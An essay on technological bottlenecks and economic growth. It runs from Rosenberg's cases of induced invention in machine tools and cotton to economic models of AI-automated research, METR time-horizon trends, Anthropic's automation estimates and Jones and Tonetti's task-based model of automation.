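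A. L. De Leeuw of the Cincinnati Milling Machine Company found that milling cutters gave out before the machines driving them reached full power. The company designed a cutter that removed 50 per cent more metal per horsepower. Rosenberg thought much of the progress in machine tools came from alternating improvements of this kind, in which a better machine made a better cutter worth having, and the new cutter then made the machine the limiting part again.

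### Spinning and weaving

The best-known alternation of this kind took much longer. It already took several spinners to supply one weaver with yarn when John Kay patented his flying shuttle in 1733, and the shuttle let weavers work much faster. Spinning caught up only in the 1760s, with James Hargreaves's spinning jenny and Richard Arkwright's water frame. The gap was more than thirty years, though cotton weavers had also been slow to adopt the shuttle.

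By the 1780s, spinning machines were making more yarn than weavers could use. Edmund Cartwright patented a power loom in 1785, but it worked badly, and power looms did not replace most hand weavers until the 1830s. Weaving was therefore a bottleneck for about fifty years. The cotton industry still grew rapidly, because people moved into weaving. By a common estimate, the number of hand weavers in Britain rose from about 75,000 in 1795 to 240,000 in 1820. They earned well at first, but their pay collapsed long before the last of them quit.

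An economy can grow quickly during a long bottleneck if it has spare workers to move into the slow work. Baumol's town grew this way while pump makers became teachers, but its growth faded as it ran out of pump makers. Britain's cotton industry could draw workers from the rest of the country, and inventors improved the loom before that supply ran out.

### Strikes and blockades

Employers also looked for machines when workers went on strike. In 1825 Manchester cotton manufacturers facing a strike by skilled spinners asked the engineer Richard Roberts for help, and he invented a spinning machine that needed much less skill to run. A strike of boiler-makers led William Fairbairn to develop a riveting machine, which he patented in 1837. By his account, two men and a boy could now fix as many rivets in an hour as three men and a boy had fixed in a twelve-hour day, which cut the labour needed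 from 48 hours to 3.

Rosenberg suspected that employers cared even more about disruption from strikes than about the level of wages. If so, the people who do the last essential task in a process have the most bargaining power when everything else is automated, but that is also when their employer has the most reason to replace them.

Interrupted supplies had a similar effect. When a British blockade cut Germany off from Chilean nitrates in the First World War, German chemists perfected a way to make nitrogen compounds from air. The United States developed synthetic rubber after Japan occupied the plantations of southeast Asia. In these cases inventors knew a market existed, because customers had been buying the missing material for years.

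In *Necessity Is the Mother of Invention*, Hanlon (2015) tested one of Rosenberg's examples. The American Civil War deprived British mills of cotton from the South, so they turned to lower-quality Indian cotton. Hanlon found that inventors responded with technology that made Indian cotton more productive, and that the relative price of Indian cotton then recovered. This is better evidence than a list of inventions, because the war changed what inventors had reason to work on without directly changing what they knew. Clancy's *When Extreme Necessity is the Mother of Invention* describes how the share of American patent applications about remote work rose suddenly during the Covid pandemic.

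### Hirschman's advice to poor countries

Albert Hirschman had already turned this reasoning into a policy. Many development economists in the 1950s wanted poor countries to build a range of industries at once, so that each would provide customers for the others. In *The Strategy of Economic Development* (1958), Hirschman replied that a country able to do that would not be poor. He thought poor countries mainly lacked the ability to make and carry out investment decisions. He recommended letting some industries get ahead, so that officials and firms could see from the resulting shortages what to build next. A new steelworks, for instance, might create an obvious need for a better port.

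Rosenberg took the term "inducement mechanism" from this book. Following the idea as advice is riskier than using it to explain history, because if nobody builds the port, the country is left with a steelworks it can't fully use.

### Bottlenecks that lasted

Rosenberg admitted that historical examples prove nothing by themselves. His examples also come mostly from the record of successful inventions, which seldom includes bottlenecks that nobody removed. He limited his claim to problems whose solutions were "within the capacity of society at the time", and the claim depends heavily on that condition. A bottleneck leads to its own solution only if someone notices it, is able to remove it and expects to profit from doing so.

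Farmers often could not research their own problems. Rosenberg pointed out that a factory engineer who saw a machine fail usually had the training to improve it, but a farmer with a poor crop had to wait for help from agricultural colleges, plant geneticists and soil chemists.

Sometimes a problem was obvious but nobody could solve it. Armourers in the sixteenth century tried to keep up with firearms by making thicker plate. A suit made for the Duke of Guise in 1588 weighed over 100 pounds without the leg pieces. By the middle of the seventeenth century, infantry commonly wore nothing stronger than a leather jerkin.

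Cotton picking became a bottleneck after Eli Whitney's gin of 1793 made it quick to separate the fibre from the seeds. Inventors patented a mechanical picker in 1850, but farmers could not buy a practical one until the 1940s, about 150 years after the gin. The machine was hard to build, since cotton ripens unevenly and tears easily. The reward for building it was also smaller because planters at first forced enslaved people to pick the crop and later paid pickers very little.

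Batteries held back electric cars for over a century. Carmakers were selling electric cars in the 1890s, but the lead-acid battery was heavy and slow to charge. Lithium-ion batteries, invented in 1973, made mass-produced electric cars practical only around 2010. Carmakers had little reason to pay for better batteries while petrol cars sold well. Chicago Booth's *Lopsided Innovation Causes Productivity Slowdowns* recounts that clean-energy laws revived their interest in the 1990s, and that the federal government allocated billions to batteries and charging stations in 2009.

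### Uneven progress and the American slowdown

The battery example comes from *Bottlenecks* (Acemoglu, Autor and Patterson, 2024), which tries to measure how much such imbalances slow productivity growth. They wanted to explain why American productivity grew slowly while computers improved so fast. In their theory, an industry innovates by combining improvements in its inputs. A carmaker can't build a much better car from better software and sensors if batteries and tyres stay the same.

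They tested this on 462 American manufacturing industries between 1977 and 2007. For each five-year period they compared an industry's total factor productivity growth with that of its suppliers, weighting each supplier by how much the industry bought from it. Their basic estimate is

$$g=0.81\,\bar g_s-0.74\,\mathrm{Var}(g_s)+\text{other terms}$$

where *g* is the industry's growth, *ḡ_s* is its suppliers' average growth and Var(*g_s*) is the variance, a measure of how unequal the suppliers' growth rates are. Suppose an industry buys equally from two suppliers. If one improves by 20 per cent in five years and the other not at all, the industry's productivity grows by about 0.7 percentage points less than if both had improved by 10 per cent. If one improves by 30 per cent and the other gets 10 per cent worse, the loss is about 3 points.

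The variance in productivity growth across manufacturing industries roughly tripled after the mid-1970s, largely because computers and semiconductors pulled ahead. Industries such as pharmaceuticals, basic chemicals and electronic connectors lagged. Manufacturing productivity grew by an average of 3.3 per cent a year in 1997–2007. Acemoglu and colleagues calculate that it would have grown by 6.5 per cent if suppliers' growth had been as even as in 1977–87, which would remove most of the slowdown.

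Because industries and their suppliers might simply have good and bad years together, they repeated the analysis using only the part of American suppliers' growth that they could predict from productivity in France, Germany and Britain. The effect was about the same size. They also found that inventors patent less in a field when progress in the fields it draws on is uneven.

Even so, the result is uncertain and seems to depend on which productivity figures one trusts. Fernald and Piga (2023), in *Comment on "Bottlenecks"*, object that the productivity figures differ greatly from those in other datasets. When they repeated the analysis with better but less detailed data, uneven progress among suppliers seemed, if anything, to help. The lack of detail probably doesn't fully explain the different result, because Acemoglu and colleagues found a drag in European and American data with only 30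 industries per country.

The equation is also a poor guide to the much larger gaps AI might create. If one supplier's productivity stays flat and the other's more than doubles in five years, the equation implies that any further improvement would harm the customer, although in the theory behind it a better input always helps.

If the estimates are roughly right, they pose a problem for Rosenberg's argument, because the imbalance grew for three decades without attracting enough invention to correct it. Judging by patents, much of the effort went to the fields that were already advancing fastest. The number of patents granted in the United States rose from 99,000 in 1990 to 208,000 in 2010, and electronics and information technology accounted for about four-fifths of the increase.

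The theory contains a reason for this. Other things equal, research effort in an industry is proportional to

$$\left(\frac{\pi}{\kappa}\right)^{1/(1-\gamma)}$$

where π (pi) is the reward for an innovation, κ (kappa) is the cost of a unit of research, and γ (gamma), between zero and one, is higher when extra research loses its force more slowly. Suppose γ is 0.5, and an innovation at the bottleneck earns twice as much as one elsewhere but research there costs four times as much. The bottleneck then gets only a quarter of the effort. Much of the benefit also goes to other industries that build on the innovation, and the inventor is not paid for that.

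By the same reasoning, removing a bottleneck can be very valuable. Once the transistor replaced the bulky, fragile vacuum tube, engineers could improve computers, telephones and amplifiers all at once. Acemoglu and colleagues make what they call a "perhaps even rash" prediction that productivity in the whole economy will rise sharply if the lagging industries catch up. They leave open whether markets tend to remove bottlenecks or make the imbalance worse.

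### Aiming at the slow tasks

Coey makes the same point as Rosenberg in criticizing the growth models that economists now apply to AI. In the model by Jones and Tonetti, a single stock of ideas raises productivity on every task, and nobody can direct research at the tasks that hold output back. Coey expects firms to have intense incentives to direct research at those tasks.

The machine shop shows how much this could matter. The table's second column repeats the earlier example, where each year cutting time halves and inspection gets 1 per cent faster. In the other two columns, engineers spend each year on the step where they can save the most time, and the other step does not improve.

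| Year | Output per hour if engineers only work on cutting | If a year's work halves either step | If a year's work halves cutting but trims inspection by only 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 8.1 | 9.4 | 7.8 |
| 10 | 10.9 | 51 | 10.8 |
| 20 | 12.2 | 1,600 | 17 |

If inspection is as easy to improve as cutting, redirecting the engineers removes the bottleneck, and output keeps growing by about 41 per cent a year. If inspection is much harder to improve, the engineers spend nearly all their later years on it, and growth settles at about 5 per cent a year, five times the rate in the second column but far from explosive.

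Economic theory partly supports Coey. Acemoglu (2014), in *Localized and Biased Technologies*, connects the 1960s debate about induced invention with newer work on directed technological change. In that work, a scarce input attracts inventors because it is expensive, while an abundant one attracts them because more people use it. Scarcity matters more when the elasticity of substitution is below one, as bottleneck arguments assume. The assumption that makes a slow task hold back output so much therefore also makes the task a good target for research, though it does not make the research any easier.

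The best reply to Coey is that some bottlenecks are physical, legal or matters of taste, so extra research may do little to shift them. *Comment on Barnett 2025* makes a version of the physical argument. It criticizes a forecast that if AI multiplied the remote workforce by a thousand, output would reach between 1.5 and 300 times today's level, depending on how easily remote work can replace other work. The comment argues that even if remote and on-site work are good substitutes now, they could quickly become poor ones after so large a change, leaving on-site work as the bottleneck. Firms would then have an enormous incentive to invent better robots. But engineers have to build and test robots in real time, so progress could look more like the last column of the table than the one before it.

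Legal limits vary more than this reply suggests, because engineers can invent ways around some of them. In the 1840s the Admiralty restricted the form of a railway bridge over the Menai Strait so that ships could pass. The engineers devised a new kind of tubular iron bridge, and what they learned about the strength of iron helped them design ships, cranes and tall buildings. A law that says a doctor must sign each prescription leaves much less room for ingenuity. Better machines also don't help where customers want a person to do the work, as at a concert.

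AI could also increase the number of bottlenecks that get attention. Rosenberg observed that industrial countries leave most of the problems within their reach unsolved, because somebody first has to pick a problem and pursue it. Skilled people are scarce, and most firms put them on whatever promises a quick return. If AI systems could do much of the work of engineers and chemists, firms could pursue many problems that nobody has had time for. With a thousand times as many engineers, the cotton picker might have taken less than 150 years to develop, though each new design would still have had to wait for a crop to ripen.

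## I. J. Good in 1965: machines that design better machines

In Rosenberg's account, people did the inventing, and a shortage of skilled engineers limited how many bottlenecks they could remove. I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime code-breaking, imagined a machine that would end the shortage. According to flyingpenguin's *Good 1964*, he gave talks on artificial intelligence in 1962 and 1963 and turned them into a long chapter, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965).

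Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design a better one, and so on. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Some later quotations leave out that condition. Good thought it more likely than not that such a machine would arrive in the twentieth century, in a passage that Vernor Vinge quotes in *The coming technological singularity*.

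If Good was right, most bottlenecks in the 1960s debate would be temporary. The machine shop needs an inspection robot, and Baumol's town needs a better way to teach. A machine that could invent both would leave only limits that no invention can remove, such as a concert audience's wish to hear people play.

Good's definition of an ultraintelligent machine assumes away much of the bottleneck problem, because a machine that surpasses people at *all* intellectual work leaves no step of research to them. Good thought the computers of his day were faster and more accurate than people at routine calculation but less imaginative. A machine that did nine-tenths of research brilliantly but needed people for the rest would not be ultraintelligent, and the human part could slow the research.

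It is unclear whether any economist replied to Good in the 1960s. He was writing for computer scientists, and most of his chapter is about how a brain or a machine might represent meaning and recall information. Growth theory also had no obvious place for his idea, because models like Solow's took technology as given.

### Whether each improvement pays for the next

Good's claim that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow also depends on how hard it is to keep improving the machines. If every machine designs a successor 10 per cent better than itself, the fiftieth successor is more than a hundred times as good as the original. But if each gain is half the one before (10 per cent, then 5, then 2.5), no successor is ever more than about 21 per cent better than the original. Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) therefore treats the intelligence explosion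 as a question about the returns on reinvested thinking.

Economists usually describe research with an equation like this:

$$\dot A=R^{\lambda}A^{1-\beta}$$

Here *A* is the level of technology, *R* is research effort, and the left-hand side is the rate at which technology improves. The exponent λ (lambda) is below one when researchers duplicate each other's work, and β (beta) is larger when the difficulty of finding new ideas rises faster. In the long run, each doubling of research effort produces *r* = λ/β doublings of technology.

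When people do all the research, technology can't grow faster than *r* times the growth in the number of researchers. In Good's case, better technology supplies more research effort, because better software lets the same computers do more thinking. If *r* is above one, each doubling of technology takes less time than the one before. Suppose the first takes a year and the time falls by 10 per cent with each doubling. The equation then implies infinitely many doublings within ten years. That can't happen in reality, so some other limit would have to end the process, perhaps after a great deal of progress.

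If *r* is below one, each doubling takes longer than the last, even though machines do all the research. So Good's conclusion could fail even without a human bottleneck.

### Experiments, computing power and judgement

Suppose a project to improve an AI model takes ten weeks. Researchers spend five weeks writing code, four weeks waiting for experiments to run, and one week deciding what to try and what the results mean. If AI writes the code instantly, the project takes five weeks, so research goes twice as fast. To go much faster, the laboratory has to shorten the experiments.

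Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, consider two bottlenecks of this kind. Training a new model from scratch takes months, and testing a new algorithm often takes a lot of computing power. They find possible workarounds for both. For instance, an algorithm that is twice as efficient lets a laboratory run twice as many experiments on the same chips, which could cut the four weeks of waiting in the example to two. But some experiments may have to be large, because a method that works on a small model can fail on a big one.

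How much this matters depends on how easily extra thinking can replace extra experiments. Estimates of the elasticity of substitution between research labour and computing power vary too widely to settle the question, from zero, where each project needs a fixed amount of both, to above one.

The number of researchers who can usefully work at once may also be limited. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* raises this as a problem for the usual models, which treat better software as a larger research workforce. If λ, the exponent on the number of researchers, is 0.5, a hundred times as many researchers make progress only ten times as fast. Amdahl made the same objection to connecting large numbers of processors.

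Judgement takes only one week in the example, but it would take up all of the project's time if every other step were instant. It also affects the other steps, because a researcher who picks better experiments needs fewer of them. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, list this "research taste" among the things economists have yet to model.

### Feedback between sectors

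Software research is only one of the activities that AI might speed up. In *Is Automating AI Research Enough for a Growth Explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson, Basil Halperin, Thomas Houlden and Anton Korinek worked out when progress in several sectors would reinforce itself. With their estimates, growth keeps accelerating if

$$f_S+5f_h+0.5f_A+f_Y>1$$

Each *f* is the share of tasks that AI does: *f_S* in software research, *f_h* in research on computer chips, *f_A* in all other research, and *f_Y* in producing goods and services. The numbers in front of the *f* terms combine the returns to each kind of research with the effect of reinvesting the extra output. Chip research has the largest weight because chips have doubled in performance about five times for every doubling of research effort. For software the figure is about one, and for technology in general it is about a third.

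| AI's share of software research | AI's share of tasks in the other three areas | Left side of the condition |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 1.0 |
| 100% | 5% | 1.3 |
| 50% | 5% | 0.8 |
| 14% | 14% | 1.05 |

Automating software research alone puts the economy on the borderline of explosive growth, and a little automation elsewhere pushes it over. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) simulate a case like the second row, with 5 per cent automation outside software, and find that growth becomes infinite within six years. According to *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* in World Commerce Review, explosive growth requires that every dollar the economy spends on running AI eventually return more than a dollar of output.

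The last row is suspect because it implies that growth would accelerate forever once AI did a seventh of the tasks in every sector. The 2025 model gives this result because it uses Cobb-Douglas functions, which let enough AI labour make up for any shortage of human labour. Davidson and his colleagues list bottlenecks first among the things the model leaves out.

Their 2026 paper does consider bottlenecks, and finds that they don't overturn the result if the automation of tasks advances fast enough. A formula from Karthik Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* helps to explain how this can happen. Suppose the tasks in research are complements, with an elasticity σ below one, and AI can do a share α of them. Even with unlimited AI labour, research output cannot exceed

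$$\bar R=\frac{L}{(1-\alpha)^{1/(1-\sigma)}}$$

where *L* is the number of human researchers. If σ is zero, this is Amdahl's ceiling again. At Tadepalli's preferred value of 0.61, AI that can do half the tasks raises the ceiling to 5.9 times what people would achieve alone, and AI that can do 90 per cent raises it to about 370 times.

The ceiling stops research from accelerating only if it stays fixed or rises too slowly. Suppose each doubling of technology takes twice the research effort of the last. The ceiling then has to double each time, which it does if the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks by about a quarter, or by half if σ is zero. People always remain in research in this model, but they concentrate on a smaller and smaller part of it. If AI instead stopped at 90 per cent of the tasks, research could still become hundreds of times more productive, but progress would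 eventually slow as ideas got harder to find.

Trammell and Korinek conclude that automating research would speed up an economic transformation but might not cause one by itself, because people might still be a bottleneck in making goods.

### Able to do the work, and cheap enough to do a lot of it

Earlier models of an intelligence explosion measured AI research labour as a single quantity, so enough copies of a weak model could replace a strong one. Tadepalli points out that by the same logic, enough first-year computer science students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. *Efficiency vs Capability* therefore separates progress in capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from progress in efficiency, how much useful work it does on those tasks with a given amount of computing power.

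The table shows research output as a multiple of what the human researchers would produce alone, calculated from the paper's formulas with σ again at 0.61.

| Tasks AI can do | AI labour equal to the human staff | 10 times the human staff | 100 times | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 4.3 | 5.5 | 5.9 |
| 90% | 2 | 11 | 68 | 370 |
| 99% | 2 | 11 | 101 | 134,000 |

In the top row, more AI labour soon stops helping because people still do half the tasks. In the first column of results, learning to do more tasks doesn't help because a fixed number of chips can do only a limited amount of work. Output cannot exceed the human and AI labour combined, however versatile the AI is. Efficiency matters here because it increases the number of researchers, as population growth does in ordinary growth models.

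With a fixed number of chips and people, progress keeps accelerating only if AI's efficiency and capability both improve faster than research gets harder. Tadepalli estimates a return for each, which must be above one. The computing power AI needs to do the same task falls by a factor of about 2.5 each year, while the number of researchers at leading laboratories has grown by a factor of about 2.4 a year. That gives a return of 1.07 for efficiency, which is barely enough. The return for capability is 3.45, so efficiency looks like the bottleneck.

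Both figures are very uncertain. In 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from the range of published evidence, both conditions held in 49 per cent. Tadepalli warns against reading this as the probability of an intelligence explosion. A firmer result is that efficiency had the lower return in 80 per cent of the simulations. However, the model has a large gap, because it counts only the computing power that runs AI researchers, not what their experiments need.

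### Longer tasks

The capability estimate relies on time horizons. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has measured these for several years by timing skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and giving the same tasks to AI models. A model's time horizon is how long skilled people take on tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the longest horizon is now doubling about every 3.6 months. It was about an hour in March 2025 and has reached 27 hours on METR's new, harder tasks.

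The trend in time horizons is more reliable than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent, but a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3, so a horizon of 27 hours could be anywhere from 12 to 62.

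METR can check the answers to all these tasks, which is not true of much research. METR also asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, adds that on real work inside OpenAI, the length of task that AI could complete 80 per cent of the time grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend suggests. Time horizons are therefore good evidence that programming is becoming less of a bottleneck, but they give little information about judgement and none about the cost of running the models or the time experiments take.

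Tadepalli's conclusion also changes little if time horizons grow faster. With a doubling time of 3.6 months instead of the paper's 4.3, the return for capability rises from 3.45 to about 4.1, but efficiency remains the bottleneck.

### Inside Anthropic

In September 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, estimated that Claude had led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Marina Favaro and Phillie Wright sorted the work into 378 categories, weighted each by the staff time it took, and had Anthropic's own models rate how far each was automated. The ratings for each category could show which steps still depend on people, but Anthropic published only the totals.

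These totals imply much slower automation than the time horizons do. Under Tadepalli's assumptions, each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60 per cent of the work that only people could do before, so the human share should have fallen by about 70 per cent in those six months. Anthropic estimates that it fell by about a quarter. Putting that rate into Tadepalli's formula, with everything else unchanged, lowers the return for capability from 3.45 to about 0.8. Capability would then be the bottleneck, and progress would not keep accelerating on its own.

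This comparison is rough because Claude may be able to lead work that the staff have not yet handed over, and because six months is a short period, especially when it began with almost no automation. Still, the comparison shows how much the conclusion about efficiency depends on treating success at METR's tasks as success at research.

METR also studied Anthropic's overall rate of progress, using internal data and interviews with staff between August and October. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR found that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous 18 months, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. It attributed about 80 per cent of the speed-up to the use of AI, though with a lot of uncertainty, and was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause. AI mostly assisted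 researchers instead of working alone, so the share of work that Claude leads leaves out much of its contribution.

Anthropic's employees gave much higher estimates in informal polls, saying the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. If individuals worked that much faster while the company moved only 1.9 times as fast, Amdahl's formula would imply that AI was speeding up only about half of the research process. But METR considered the polls very weak evidence. In May, METR (2026) had criticized an earlier Anthropic staff survey on similar grounds, partly because the sample was small and people find such questions hard to answer accurately.

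METR saw no major obstacle in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop progress over the next 12 months, though with little confidence. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, takes the report as a sign that no clear bottleneck blocks AI from improving itself, but regrets that Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks from the published version. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the cuts, saying the details would help others go faster (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). Outsiders can therefore see the speed-up but not what might limit it. Anthropic's staff and computing power were also growing throughout, so the speed-up does not show that AI research could keep accelerating without more of either.

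### Computing power

How far AI research could speed up without more chips depends partly on how much of recent AI progress came from better software. Tadepalli attributes 46 per cent of the growth in time horizons to software and the rest to computing power. If the software share is higher, AI can take over more tasks without more chips. Even at the slower rate of automation in Anthropic's figures, a software share above about 58 per cent would bring the return for capability back above one. Tadepalli's simulations include shares from 31 to 71 per cent.

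This split counts only the computing power used to train models, not the computing power used in experiments to find better software. Better algorithms could therefore be the main source of progress even if experiments are the bottleneck in finding them. A laboratory could test whether experiments are the bottleneck by giving similar research teams the same AI models but different numbers of chips, and comparing how much each team discovered.

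## Charles Jones and others: weak links in models of AI and growth

AI could greatly speed up research and still change the economy slowly if people remain essential to using the discoveries. Growth economists study this possibility with models that divide production into tasks. They borrowed the idea of a weak link from the study of poor countries.

### From a failed seal to a theory of AI

Michael Kremer wanted to explain why workers in rich countries earn so much more than workers in poor ones. His 1993 paper, "The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development", takes its name from the rubber seals that stiffened in the cold and destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. In Kremer's model, a product goes through many steps, and a mistake in one step can ruin the product even if workers do the others well.

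Suppose a pump housing needs ten steps and each goes right 90 per cent of the time. Only about 35 of every 100 housings will have no defects. Perfecting one step raises that number to about 39. But if the other nine steps are perfect, perfecting the last one raises the number from 90 to 100. A careful worker is therefore worth most among other careful workers, so small differences in skill can lead to large differences in pay.

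In "Intermediate Goods and Weak Links in the Theory of Economic Development" (2011), Charles Jones added an elasticity of substitution below one, which means that an economy can make up for a poor input only with difficulty. He also added purchases between firms. If firms spend half their revenue on other firms' goods, a 1 per cent loss in everyone's productivity makes those goods more expensive too, and eventually lowers output by about 2 per cent (1 + ½ + ¼ and so on).

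In 2017 Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied Baumol's reasoning to AI. In their model, machines do the progressive tasks and people do the stagnant ones. Tasks keep passing from people to machines, whereas Baumol's sectors stayed either progressive or stagnant. Each newly automated task raises capital's share of income, while the falling cost of tasks that machines already do lowers it. The two effects can cancel out, so a country can automate for a century with steady growth and a steady labour share, much as the United States did. They also found that growth could explode if AI took over every task in both production and research.

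Their model took the pace of automation as given and assumed that machines never got better at a task once they had taken it over. Benjamin Jones and Xiaojie Liu dropped both assumptions in 2024. None of this work measured how much of past growth came from automation.

### Machines and people, task by task

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, tried to measure it. They write output as

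$$Y=Z\left(\sum_i Y_i^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}},\qquad Y_i=a_iK_i+b_iL_i$$

σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks, not between capital and labour. *Y_i* is the amount of task *i* done, *K_i* and *L_i* are the machines and workers doing it, *a_i* and *b_i* are their respective productivities, and *Z* covers everything else. Tasks are complements, but within each task machines and workers are perfect substitutes, so firms use whichever is cheaper.

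For example, if σ is 0.5 and ten tasks are each done in an amount of 10, output is 1. If nine of them become unlimited, output rises to 10, the amount of the task that is still limited.

Jones and Tonetti set σ, the elasticity of substitution among tasks, at 0.3 for two reasons. First, most estimates of the elasticity between capital and labour are below one, with a mean of about 0.3 in the survey by Gechert and colleagues, and in this model the elasticity among tasks is always lower than that between capital and labour. Second, computers' share of income in American business fell from 4.3 per cent around 2000 to 3.0 per cent, even though a chip has about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s. With an elasticity above one, buyers would have spent a growing share of their money on computers as they became cheaper. The evidence from computers is good for machines that could do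 only certain tasks but weaker for AI, because computers' share would rise if they took over new tasks quickly enough.

The model also implies that automating a task adds nothing to productivity at first. Suppose a shop pays a worker $20 to inspect a pump housing, and the cost of having a robot do it has just fallen to $20. Switching to the robot saves the shop nothing. If the robot's cost then falls by 3.6 per cent a year relative to the worker's, the shop saves about $6 per housing after ten years and $10 after twenty. This result assumes that machines get cheaper gradually. If a new AI model could suddenly do the inspection for $2, the shop would save $18 at once.

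### Seventy years of automation

The data cover American private business from 1950 to 2023, farming for nearly as long, and four industries from 1987 to 2017. Official statistics include output, inputs and income shares, but nobody records which tasks machines have taken over. Jones and Tonetti therefore used ChatGPT to list a hundred or more essential tasks for each sector, all of which people could do in principle, and to estimate how far each was automated in different decades. By these estimates, machines did 33 per cent of tasks in private business in 1950 and 81 per cent in 2023, taking over about 1.7 per cent of the remaining human tasks each year.

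The next step is to calculate how fast the machines improved. When people have fewer tasks to do, more of them can work on each one. With σ at 0.3, this alone raises the effective productivity of labour by 1.7/(1 − 0.3), or 2.4 per cent a year. The actual rise was 2.3 per cent, which implies that people did not get better at any given task. Total factor productivity grew by 1.2 per cent a year, so the gain must have come from machines. Since machines account for only 35 per cent of costs, their productivity at a task must have grown about 3.6 points a year faster than people's.

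That figure is a minimum if the tasks that firms automate use at least as much labour as the average human task. Jones and Tonetti think they do, because work that is hard for people, such as long calculations, is often easy for machines. Their main result is that the gap was at least 3 points in every sector.

| Sector | Human tasks automated each year | Minimum gap between machines and people | Minimum gap if automation was half as fast |
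|---|---|---|---|
| Private business | 1.7% | 3.6 points | 0.1 |
| Farming | 2.0% | 3.2 | 0.7 |
| Motor vehicles | 2.4% | 5.5 | 1.4 |
| Retail | 1.6% | 8.5 | 2.2 |
| Software | 3.2% | 3.8 | −1.0 |
| Computers | 4.2% | 9.5 | 2.0 |

The last column shows that the minimum gap for private business almost disappears if ChatGPT overestimated the pace of automation by a factor of two. Such an overestimate could easily have happened, because the estimates rest on a language model's reading of history, and the printed instructions for the car industry even refer to "the fraction of farms" that have automated each task. In the January version, Jones and Tonetti called this step the "weak link" in their results. They put the gap at 5 points or more in that version, and at 3 points two months later.

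They also calculate what would have happened if machines had kept improving since 1950 but had never taken over another task. Private business would have lost at least 87 per cent of its productivity growth. This minimum falls to 57 per cent if σ is 0.1. The finding supports Aghion and his co-authors' view that growth depends on moving tasks to machines, not only on making machines better at what they already do.

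### What free machines would add

Suppose AI does part of the economy's work in unlimited amounts at no cost and automation then stops. If that work originally accounted for a share *s* of income, Jones and Tonetti calculate that output is multiplied by

$$\left(\frac{1}{1-s}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{1-\sigma}}$$

They estimate that work that can be done remotely on a computer accounts for about a third of national income. With σ at 0.3, automating all of it at no cost would raise output by only about 19 per cent. Conversable Economist cites the same figure from Jones's journal article, but for automating half of all inputs, which matches the formula if σ is 0.2.

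These small gains depend on the assumption that the amount of every other task stays the same, so the accountants and programmers whom AI replaces do nothing else. If the freed workers and equipment moved to the remaining tasks and were just as useful there, the exponent would be 1/(1 − σ). The table gives output as a multiple of its original level in both cases.

| Elasticity among tasks | A third automated, freed inputs idle | A third automated, freed inputs move | 95% automated, freed inputs idle | 95% automated, freed inputs move |
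|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.11 | 1.7 | 2.1 | 42 |
| 0.3 | 1.19 | 1.8 | 3.6 | 72 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.3 | 20 | 400 |
| 0.75 | 3.4 | 5.1 | 8,000 | 160,000 |

At an elasticity of 0.3, the gain from automating a third of the work is about four times as large if people and equipment move to the remaining work as it is if they don't. If office work were automated, the gain would probably fall between these two cases at first, because an accountant needs years to retrain as an electrician and would then need tools and a van.

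### Why growth speeds up so slowly

To forecast growth, Jones and Tonetti add research to the model. Firms and governments spend a fixed share of output on research, which produces ideas. Ideas make machines much better and people slightly better, so machines take over more tasks, output rises, and there is more money for research.

Ideas also get harder to find. *The Limits to Explosive Growth*, from the Foundation for American Innovation, cites a finding that the United States has to double its research effort every 13 years to keep income per person growing at a constant rate. It treats this as a serious problem for forecasts of explosive growth. But growth can still explode in Jones and Tonetti's model, which includes a severe form of the problem. In the model, each time ideas double, research must increase eightfold to keep ideas growing at the same rate.

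They run it with two sets of numbers. In one, machines improve as they have in private business since 1950. Growth in income per person rises from 2 per cent a year to only 2.5 per cent by 2075, and income in 2060 is 13 per cent higher than it would have been without the acceleration. In the other, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth starts at 4.2 per cent in 2020, passes 6 per cent by 2030 and approaches 10 per cent by 2040. Income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential task always needs a person. (Some limit that the model omits, such as land or energy, would come first.)

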